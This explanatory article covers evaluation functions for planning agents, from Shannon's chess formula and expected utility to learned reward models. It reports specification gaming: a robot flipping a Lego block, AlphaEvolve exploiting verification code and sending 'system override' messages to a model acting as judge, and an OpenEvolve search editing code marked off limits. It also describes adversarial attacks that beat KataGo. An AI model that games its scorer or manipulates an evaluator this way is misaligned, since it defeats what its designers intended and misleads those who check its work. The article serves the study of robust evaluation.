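# Evaluation functions for planning agents: hand-coded scores, learned reward models and human raters

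## How a planning agent uses a score

A planning agent is a program that decides what to do by predicting where different courses of action would lead and comparing the results. Route finders, chess programs and many robot controllers work this way. In *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, Geffner and Bonet (2013) contrast planning with programming the behaviour directly and with having the machine learn it by trial and error. A planner derives its behaviour from a model of how its actions and sensors work.

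The evaluation function, or scorer, is the part of the planner that judges predicted results. It may be a formula written by an engineer, a model trained on data, or a person who rates the options. The planner has no other basis for preferring one predicted result to another, so when the score differs from what the designers want (the plan's true value), the planner follows the score.

Early AI planners mostly used goals, which a final state either meets or fails, rather than graded scores. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) explained that goals alone are too little to act on, because they give no way to choose between two plans that both achieve the goal and no guidance when no plan does. In the paper's example, a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. Outcomes that meet the goal differ in how long the monkey took, how many bananas it got and whether it slipped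 on a peel, and many of them are worse than outcomes without bananas. Programmers had been adding numerical evaluation functions to make these distinctions, but Wellman and Doyle objected that the functions had no defined meaning, so nobody could check whether they were any good.

Williamson and Hanks (1994), in *Utility-Directed Planning*, built a planner called Pyrrhus that replaced the bare goal with a formula for scoring plans. Each goal had a value that held steady until a deadline and shrank afterwards, and a separate term fell as the plan used up resources. In their simulated transport problems, finding the best plan was sometimes harder than finding any plan that worked and sometimes much easier, depending on the formula. Pyrrhus could compute an upper limit on the score of a half-built plan and drop the plan if the limit was too low.

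### One planning step

A planning step has four parts. The planner generates proposals, which are candidate plans. A predictive model forecasts the outcome of each. The scorer rates the outcomes. A selection rule then turns the ratings into a choice. The textbook selection rule is to take the plan with the highest expected score:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan, $o$ is an outcome, $P(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability the model gives that outcome under that plan, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's score. If the world is perfectly predictable, the sum has one term, so ranking the outcomes is enough to rank the plans. Wellman and Doyle point out that under uncertainty a ranking of outcomes is not enough, and the agent needs preferences over probability distributions of outcomes.

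The formula ranges over every possible plan, but a real planner compares only the plans it has generated, so it cannot choose an excellent plan that isn't among them.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, describe a concrete case, a simulated robot arm that has to open a drawer. Their planner uses a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It starts from a cloned policy, meaning a rule trained to copy demonstrations of the task. At every control step it takes the actions this policy would perform over the next 20 steps and adds random noise, 256 times over, which yields 256 proposals. A simulator plays each one out. A small neural network, trained on people's or a program's comparisons of clips, scores every step, and the planner adds the 20 step scores into a total $\hat{J}_i$ for proposal $i$. Each proposal then gets a weight

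$$w_i \propto e^{\hat{J}_i/\lambda}$$

and the planner averages the 256 action sequences by these weights. It performs only the first action of the average, observes where the arm now is, and starts again.

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. Bakshi and Bose treat $\lambda = 3$ as gentle search and $\lambda = 0.01$ as hard search. A proposal that scores one point more than another gets about 1.4 times the weight in gentle search and $e^{100}$ times the weight in hard search, which leaves the lower-scored proposal with practically no weight.

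MPPI averages its proposals, so the action it performs may not appear in any of them. If half the good plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. Bakshi and Bose measured how averaging affected true plan return and found a loss of at most 0.05 standard deviations on most of their tasks.

### Best-of-N, tree search and model-predictive control

Planners differ mainly in how they combine proposing and scoring. A best-of-N planner draws N complete plans before scoring any of them, then takes the one with the highest score. MPPI becomes best-of-N over plans as its temperature approaches zero. Some recent robot systems apply the same method to one action at a time, sampling many actions and performing the one that a learned model rates highest.

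Tree search builds plans piece by piece and uses the scores of the pieces to decide where to look next. UCT, a widely used version that Geffner and Bonet describe, repeatedly simulates futures from the current situation. At each branching point inside the tree, it picks the action with the best average result so far, adjusted by a bonus of $C\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$. Here $N$ counts the simulations that have passed through the point, $n$ counts those that took the action, and the constant $C$ controls how much the search explores. The bonus is large for actions that have rarely been tried, so the search never permanently abandons any of them. When a simulation reaches a situation not yet in the tree, UCT adds it, estimates its value by following a simple default policy to the end, and updates the averages along the path back with the result. The scores therefore affect which plans are proposed. If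 the scorer overrates a branch, the search will spend more of its simulations there, which cannot happen in best-of-N.

Model-predictive control can use either method in a loop. The agent plans over a fixed number of steps (the horizon), performs the first action, observes the result and plans again. Replanning lets it correct for bad forecasts, but whatever happens after the horizon does not count toward a plan's score. Bakshi and Bose found this problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They gave the planner the true reward to rule out errors in the scorer, and the robot's return still dropped from 575 under gentle search to 396 under hard search. In most runs at the harder settings, the robot fell over before the episode ended, a loss that a plan's score over the next 20 steps did not include. The usual remedy is to add an estimate of the reward after the horizon to the plan's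 score.

Each design has settings that control search pressure, which is how strongly the planner selects for high scores. Best-of-N has one such setting, the number of proposals. MPPI has that setting and a temperature. Planners based on the cross-entropy method repeatedly keep the top-scoring fraction of proposals and draw new ones around it, so the pressure also depends on how small that fraction is. In tree search, the settings are the depth of the tree and the number of simulations. Bakshi and Bose call temperature, sample count and the size of the fraction kept "an optimization budget against the scorer".

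Different designs can be compared using the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected plans has moved from the distribution of proposals. With 256 proposals, choosing evenly among all of them gives a divergence of 0, choosing evenly among the best 64 gives $\ln 4$, about 1.4, and always choosing the single best gives $\ln 256$, about 5.5. The divergence does not depend on the quality of the proposals, so picking the best of 256 gives the same value whether they are variations on a competent policy or random plans.

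### The same scores, different choices

Suppose plan A is certain to lead to an outcome that scores 5, while plan B has a 0.6 probability of leading to an outcome that scores 7 and otherwise leads to one that scores 0. The expected score of B is $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 0 = 4.2$, so a planner that follows the textbook rule of maximizing expected score picks A. A planner that forecasts only the most likely outcome of each plan compares 7 with 5 and picks B. The two planners choose differently even though they have the same scorer and the same correct probabilities, so an agent's choice depends on how it uses the score as well as on the score itself.

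Forecasting only one future per plan saves computation, and some planners simplify further. Geffner and Bonet discuss FF-Replan, a program that treats every possible result of an action as one it can choose. In the example, it would treat B as a certain 7, even if the chance of success were one in a hundred. When events depart from the plan, the program plans again from its current state. Geffner and Bonet report that this works surprisingly well in many domains, perhaps because an agent can often recover from failure. In the example, if an agent that fails at B can still fall back on A, trying B first is worth $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 5 = 6.2$, compared with 5 for choosing A immediately. If failure is final, choosing B scores 0.8 points less than A on average.

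The sizes of the scores matter too. If the score of the best outcome rises from 7 to 9, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but the expected score of B becomes 5.4 and the textbook rule switches to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a similar example and concludes that ordinal scores, which carry only an order, cannot support a comparison of expected values, because an equally good set of ordinal scores may reverse the result. Comparing expected scores therefore requires scores whose gaps show how much better one outcome is than another.

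### Utility and the four axioms

Gambles are the standard way to give meaning to the gaps between scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, we can find Bangkok's score by offering the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusting the odds until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok scores 0.75.

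This procedure takes for granted that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what has to be true of someone's preferences for that to hold. Abram Demski, in a reference article on the Alignment Forum, lists their four axioms, which come to this in plain words:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or ranks them equal.
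- Transitivity: an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Continuity: if M lies between a worse gamble L and a better gamble N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same in both cases.

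Preferences that satisfy all four are called consistent, or coherent. Any agent with such preferences has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. In the version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences unchanged. For example, the traveller's cities could have utilities of 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 0.75 and 1.

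The axioms thus fix utility only up to scale and offset. A utility of 5 means nothing on its own, and adding two people's utilities requires a further assumption about how their scales compare. Scores learned from comparison labels also have no fixed scale or offset, as Bakshi and Bose note of their own scorer. This does not affect a planner that picks the option with the highest expected score. The offset does not affect MPPI either, but the scale does. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, which puts more weight on the highest-scoring samples.

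An agent can have a score for every outcome and still have inconsistent preferences. For example, the planner that scores only the most likely outcome values a gamble between outcomes scoring 7 and 0 at 0 when the chance of the 7 is below one half, and at 7 when it is above one half. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as a certain 5, so the planner breaks the continuity axiom and has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, even though its scorer ranks the outcomes consistently. People disagree about whether this matters, and much of the dispute is about whether a trader could drain money from an agent that breaks the axioms.

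### Reward, value function and reward model

Utility is easy to confuse with some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. Reward, for example, is the number a system receives after an action. It rates what has just happened, and designers use it to steer learning.

A value function estimates the total expected future reward from a given state. Geffner and Bonet give the example of an agent that earns a reward each time it reaches a piece of food, which then reappears somewhere else. Say the reward is 1 and each further step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that will reach the food on its third move earns nothing on the first two, but its current state has a value of at least $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow, so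 a planner can stop its forecast early and use a value function to score the last states it reaches. Wellman and Doyle observe that in chess, where only the result counts, the natural value of a mid-game position is the probability of winning from it, though they add that draws and the state of the match complicate even this.

A planner also has to score futures that have not happened, so it has no observed rewards for them. If the designers can write the reward as a formula, the planner can apply the formula to its forecasts. Otherwise it needs a reward model, which is trained on human or machine judgements to predict how good an output, state or action is. The neural network that scores each step in Bakshi and Bose's planner is a reward model. A reward model's predictions can be wrong in ways that the judgements it learned from were not.

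A utility function differs from all of these because it summarises an agent's choices and need not be a component of the agent. An agent that stores no numbers may still choose as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The planner that looks only at the most likely outcome does store numbers, but no utility function fits its choices.

### What the scorer takes as input

A scorer can rate only what it is given. Wellman and Doyle require the set of outcomes to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and can affect. None of the usual inputs fully meets this strict requirement.

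The simplest scorer for a robot that tidies a room takes the robot's observations as input, such as the picture from its camera. It can't account for mess hidden behind the sofa, and the robot can raise its score by turning the camera to the wall instead of tidying. A new camera may also change the scores while the room stays the same. One small test suggests that images are also harder to plan against in practice. Bakshi and Bose trained one scorer on camera frames of the drawer task and another on exact positions, using the same 500 labels. The two scorers predicted held-out labels about equally well (87% and 88%). But under hard search, the planner with the image scorer opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs, while the planner with the position scorer opened it in 11 of 20.

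Alternatively, the scorer can take the agent's estimate of the state of the world as its input. The mess behind the sofa then lowers the score even while it is out of view, provided the estimate is correct. If the robot wrongly concludes that the room is clean, the score is high. The scorer also depends on the form of the estimate. Engineers who retrain the robot's perception may change what its internal variables stand for, and a scorer built for the old variables will then give wrong scores.

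A single state also leaves out how the robot got there. The room at six o'clock looks the same whether the robot worked quietly or woke the household. Wellman and Doyle therefore allow an outcome to be the entire history of states over the agent's lifetime, which in principle omits nothing. But nobody can judge whole lifetimes, or even very many long episodes. In the drawer task, the labellers compared 50-step clips, the network learned from these comparisons to score a single observation and action, and the planner added up 20 such scores. Such a sum can reward doing things in the right order only if a later observation records what came before.

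Finally, a scorer can rate the plan itself, like a manager reading a written proposal. This lets the scorer penalize a plan for its method as well as its result. But the scorer has no forecast to work from and must figure out the consequences unaided, so a plan that reads well may still turn out badly.

Consistency and correctness are separate properties of a score. A neural network that gives each outcome one number produces a complete and transitive ranking, even if the numbers are wrong. A person can judge almost every pair of outcomes correctly and still prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This raises two questions about scorers. The first is whether their scores must express consistent preferences, and whether a planner without such preferences is worse off. The second is what happens where the scores are wrong, since the planner looks for the plans that score highest.

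## Scores written by hand

The simplest way to build a scorer is for someone who knows the task to write a formula. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, did this for chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, scored a position from White's point of view as

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

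Each $\Delta$ is White's number minus Black's. $K$, $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, three kinds of weak pawn, and $M$ is the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 exceeds all the other terms together, so checkmate outweighs any other gain. The dots stand for further terms that Shannon thought a real program should include. He called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

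Suppose White is a knight up but has two more doubled pawns than Black and three fewer legal moves, with everything else equal. The formula gives White an advantage of $3 - 0.5 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.7$ pawns.

If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. In principle, a program could find out which by following every line to the end of the game, but Shannon estimated that there are about $10^{120}$ lines from the starting position. The program can't search that many, so it uses the formula's score instead, which is 1.7 in the example. White is probably winning there, but the formula would still give 1.7 if Black had a forced checkmate in three moves.

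Some games have an exact formula for who is winning. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, you write the pile sizes in binary and check whether each column has an even number of ones. A Nim program therefore needs to look only one move ahead, while a chess program has to search further because its formula is unreliable.

Shannon's program would use a procedure called minimax. It would examine every sequence of moves to a fixed depth, apply the formula to the final positions and work backwards, assuming that White picks the move with the highest score and Black the reply with the lowest. In his example White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Minimax compares scores and never averages them, so only their order matters, and cubing every score would not change the program's choice of moves. The weights still matter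 because they determine the order. At 0.1 per legal move, ten extra legal moves make up for a missing pawn, and if that weight is too high, the program will give up pawns for too few extra moves.

### The horizon effect

Shannon warned that the formula works only in quiet positions. If White captures a queen on the last move the program examines, the formula gives White 9 points, even though Black is about to take White's queen and bring the score back to 0. Because the search stops there, the program chooses its move without accounting for the recapture. Chess programmers call this sort of error the horizon effect.

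A fixed depth also rewards putting off a loss. Suppose White's bishop is trapped, and Black will take it on the fourth half-move, the last one the program examines. White can delay this by giving up a pawn that Black has to capture first, which pushes the loss of the bishop to the sixth half-move. The program scores the first line as a loss of 3 points and the second as a loss of 1, so it gives up the pawn. It then loses the bishop as well, for a total loss of 4 points.

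The usual remedy is to keep searching captures, and sometimes checks, past the depth limit and to apply the formula only when the position is quiet, meaning that the exchanges have finished. This fixes the queen example but helps less with the trapped bishop, because a position can look quiet while a loss is still unavoidable. Bakshi and Bose's hopping robot had a similar problem with falls beyond its planner's horizon.

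### When deeper search chooses worse moves

Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal studied artificial games in which deeper minimax search, with some scorers, made the program less likely to choose a correct move. This effect is known as game-tree pathology. Programmers had generally assumed that searching deeper would make up for a crude formula.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a game has two legal moves in every position, and each position is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Wins and losses at the bottom of the tree are independent, and 61.8% of positions there are won, which is the share that stays the same from one level to the next. The scorer misjudges each position with probability 0.1.

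Suppose the program now judges a position by looking one move ahead instead of scoring it directly. If the position is lost, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, and misjudging either one makes the program label the position a win. The chance of that is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. If exactly one move wins, the program errs when it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly, which has a 9% chance. If both moves win, it errs only when it misjudges both, which has a 1% chance. These cases make up 38.2%, 47.2% and 14.6% of positions, so the average error rises from 10% to 11.7%. A second level of search raises it to 14.1%.

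The result depends on the assumption that neighbouring positions have unrelated values. If both moves from a position always led to the same result, and wins and losses were equally common, two levels of search would cut the error from 10% to 2.8%, because one misjudged position at the bottom could no longer change the final evaluation. The choice of move would make no difference in such a game, and real games fall somewhere between these two cases.

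*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes how Nau and colleagues brought the competing explanations together in 2010. They concluded that pathology is worst when a game has many moves per position, nearby positions have little similarity in value, and the scorer uses only a few distinct values. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (1985) tested another suggested cause, that all the wins in a game lie at the same depth, by running a program with two scorers. Pathology appeared with the scorer that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

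Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions in some games, which is called pathology. Chess has many moves per position, about 30 by Shannon's count, but it probably avoids most pathology because nearby positions are alike. A side that is a rook ahead usually stays a rook ahead after most of its sensible moves. It probably also helps that formulas like Shannon's take many different values and that checkmates occur at many depths. However, Nau and colleagues found that certain sub-games of chess could show pathology.

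Deeper search made chess programs stronger overall. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, and the resulting search depth was a key reason for its success. Its scorer was still a hand-built formula, with far more terms than Shannon's. Neural networks have since replaced such formulas in the strongest chess programs. Stockfish, for example, adopted a network in 2020 and later dropped its hand-written evaluation.

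### Bonuses for progress

Many planners and learning systems add up rewards from each step instead of scoring a final position. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a system that learns by trial and error may never receive it. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

An agent may earn a higher score by collecting the bonuses than by finishing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a bonus for making progress. It learned to ride in loops. If, for example, an agent gains one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away, a lap that goes 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points, and the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

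Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids this, which they set out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, called its potential. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns a bonus of

$$\gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the lap earns 10 points on the way in and loses 10 on the way back.

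With discounting, the bonuses over $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows. That leaves $-\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every plan gets the same total bonus, so the plan that was best before is still best.

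Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) later showed that potential-based bonuses remain the only safe ones even when the designer has certain kinds of information about how actions lead from state to state.

The guarantee is about the best policy over the long run. A planner that looks only 20 steps ahead still has the term $\gamma^{20}\phi(s_{20})$ in its totals, so it will favour plans that end in states with high potential. Whether this helps or does harm depends on how well the potential estimates the reward still to come. The potential can also influence learning in a similar way. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding such a bonus has the same effect as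 starting the learner with the potential as its first estimate of each state's value.

### Specification gaming

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever plan is best under the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. They had collected about 60 examples by then.

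One hand-written score comes from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm wasn't touching the block. The agent learned to turn the red block upside down on the table, which is much easier than stacking and also raises that face by about the height of one block.

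Krakovna and colleagues list two conditions that the formula left out. The red block's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block. Both are obvious once someone has seen the flipped block, but designers can easily miss one beforehand. Krakovna and colleagues add that a weaker algorithm might never find the loophole and so end up closer to the intended behaviour. A formula that has worked well with one planner may therefore fail with a stronger one.

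### Program evaluators in AlphaEvolve

Some current systems use hand-written scorers to search for computer programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones. An evaluator, which is code the user typically supplies, then runs and scores each new program. Programs that score well become the starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve's uses go well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it has suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs.

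Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best known result on another 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

One of the problems is to find how many unit spheres can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. The evaluator placed the spheres around the centre in the directions a program generated. For each pair of spheres whose centres were a distance $d < 2$ apart, it added a penalty of $2 - d$. A total of zero means the arrangement is valid. Rounding often left a tiny penalty, so the team accepted totals below about $10^{-20}$ and used a mathematical argument to turn these approximate solutions into exact ones. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement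 of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The penalty is useful during the search because it shows whether an invalid arrangement is getting closer to a valid one. On a problem about touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues likewise got better and faster results from a score based on distances than they expected from counting the cylinders that touched.

For most of these problems, the programs in the population were themselves search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a solution, and was scored on the best one it found. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates. A search that large can exploit flaws in a few lines of checking code, and Georgiev and colleagues report what they call a "cheating phenomenon".

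The first problem the team tried with AlphaEvolve asks for a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved that the true value cannot exceed 0.411. The team said that next time they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals are easy to compute exactly.

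Other evaluators had loopholes because they checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. A function can be positive at every tested point and negative in between. Terence Tao, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a blog post on the project that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code. His examples were degenerate solutions and overly forgiving scoring of approximate solutions.

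More careful checks take longer, and a search needs a great many of them. For one problem, the team compared a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For another, finding the largest object that can get around two corners in a corridor, they estimated the volume of their best shape at 1.84 and guaranteed that it was at least 1.81.

An evaluator can also score every case it tests accurately but test too few cases. The team gave AlphaEvolve a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and asked for a method that works on square grids of any size, but scored it only on grids whose side is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all those sizes, but one that the team tested on the other sizes performed inconsistently there.

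In one experiment, the evaluator relied on a language model. AlphaEvolve wrote questions for three guards in a logic puzzle, with a prize of up to $110, and a cheap model played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would win the full amount every time if the guards followed their rules, but the model could not follow the convoluted wording, so average winnings were only $83. After trying clearer wordings, AlphaEvolve turned to messages that announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth. The evaluator correctly counted winnings of the full $110 for these messages, even though they did not solve the puzzle.

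Exploits were still common in 2026. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Some programs raise their scores by returning a type of object that the evaluator does not expect. For example, if the evaluator checks a list's length, a program could return a custom list that reports a false one. The researchers had given their users an agent that scans an experiment for known loopholes before it starts, but exploits continued.

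AlphaEvolve at least cannot edit its own evaluator. OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, offered less protection. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used it to search for rules for choosing which tokens (pieces of text) a language model should keep in its working memory when space is short. The evaluator didn't check that the length of the token list a program returned matched the memory budget, and the search found a program that did nothing. In another run, the search changed code that the researchers had marked as off limits, because OpenEvolve didn't enforce the marking. They threw out the resulting program, from iteration 1264, and reported the one from iteration 1073 instead.

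A single exploit can make the rest of a run almost pointless if its inflated score keeps getting it chosen as a parent, because its descendants then spread through the population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper, in which a second agent reads each program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

Scores can also overstate a program's quality even when no one finds a loophole in the winning program. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers ran into unintentional reward hacking during this work. The final programs improved on the starting one, but the gain on test data was smaller than the researchers expected from the search scores, as often happens when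 a search picks its winner from many imperfect scores.

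## Scores learned from outcomes and comparisons

Hand-written formulas work best when a task has precise things to count or measure, such as chess pieces or the distances between spheres. Many goals that are easy to put into words lack such quantities. For example, a person can ask a household robot to keep the dishes clean, but nobody knows how to write a function that scores how well a state of the world meets that request. A planner with such a goal needs a scorer trained on examples.

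A score based on camera images depends on where the camera points, as with the tidying robot. The designers would also have to specify in advance what clean dishes look like from every angle and in every light.

In a system built on neural networks, the robot's internal estimate of the world is a long list of numbers. To write a scoring formula based on this estimate, the designers would need to know what the numbers stand for before training has settled it. They could write the formula in terms of human concepts such as "plate" and "clean", and train a second network to translate the numbers into those concepts. But then part of the scorer is learned, and errors in the translation become errors in the score.

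This is an argument from difficulty and not a proof, and it has less force for narrow tasks with a known set of objects. A learned scorer does have practical advantages. The designers can correct it with new examples and retrain it when the robot's perception changes. On the other hand, it has to extend a limited set of examples to plans that may be unlike any of them, and it can be badly wrong there. (People disagree about whether a planner with a broken learned scorer would act incoherently or would competently pursue a goal nobody intended.)

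### AlphaZero's value network

The rules of a board game define the goal exactly, but a planner still has to score unfinished games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, does this with a neural network instead of a formula like Shannon's. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance that the player whose turn it is will win (the value).

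Training goes round in a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself and chooses each move by a tree search that uses both outputs.
2. When a game ends, every position in it gets a label for whether the player to move went on to win.
3. Training adjusts the value output to predict these labels and the policy output to predict the moves that the search preferred.
4. The updated network plays the next batch of games.

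A standard penalty for a predicted win probability $v$ is $-\ln v$ if the player wins and $-\ln(1-v)$ if the player loses. Suppose the player to move wins 70% of games from some type of position. A network that predicts 0.7 for every such position has an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible, while one that predicts 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39. So with enough games, the value output approaches the actual frequency of wins. These games are between copies of the same program, so the frequency may not hold against a different opponent.

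The search resembles UCT, with two changes. At each branching point it picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is its probability under the policy output, $N$ counts the visits to the position and $n$ counts the visits to the move. With $c = 1$ and 100 visits to the position, an untried move gets a bonus of 4 if the network gives it a probability of 0.4, and a bonus of 0.1 if the probability is 0.01. The search therefore spends most of its time on moves that the network already considers plausible. When it reaches a new position, it takes the network's value estimate instead of playing the game out, and it averages this estimate into the results along the path back.

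Averaging limits the effect of a single wrong estimate. It helps less when the network's estimates are wrong for a whole type of position, because most of the positions that follow are of the same type, so their estimates are wrong too.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, uses the same method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it. This attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

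The first successful attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A hard-coded rule about passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a new attacker against the patched program.

The new attacker exploited an error in how KataGo evaluates positions. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker is a weak Go player that human amateurs beat.

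In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped, probably because the search follows the rules of Go and sometimes reaches the capture. But even at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games.

The weakness is also simple enough for people to exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

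### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network. Using a slightly different version of the same strategy, the attacker won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits.

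Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and tried two other defences. First, they repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times, with the defender playing 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. Second, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network does. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and that the method breaks down for large groups. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, the transformer program plays at the level of top humans.

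The table below gives win rates for attackers trained against each program. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
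| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence in the table failed against a newly trained attacker, and all the attacks listed use some version of the ring. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows don't form a clear trend. The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges.

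One attack on the December 2023 network didn't use rings. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from capturing back. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

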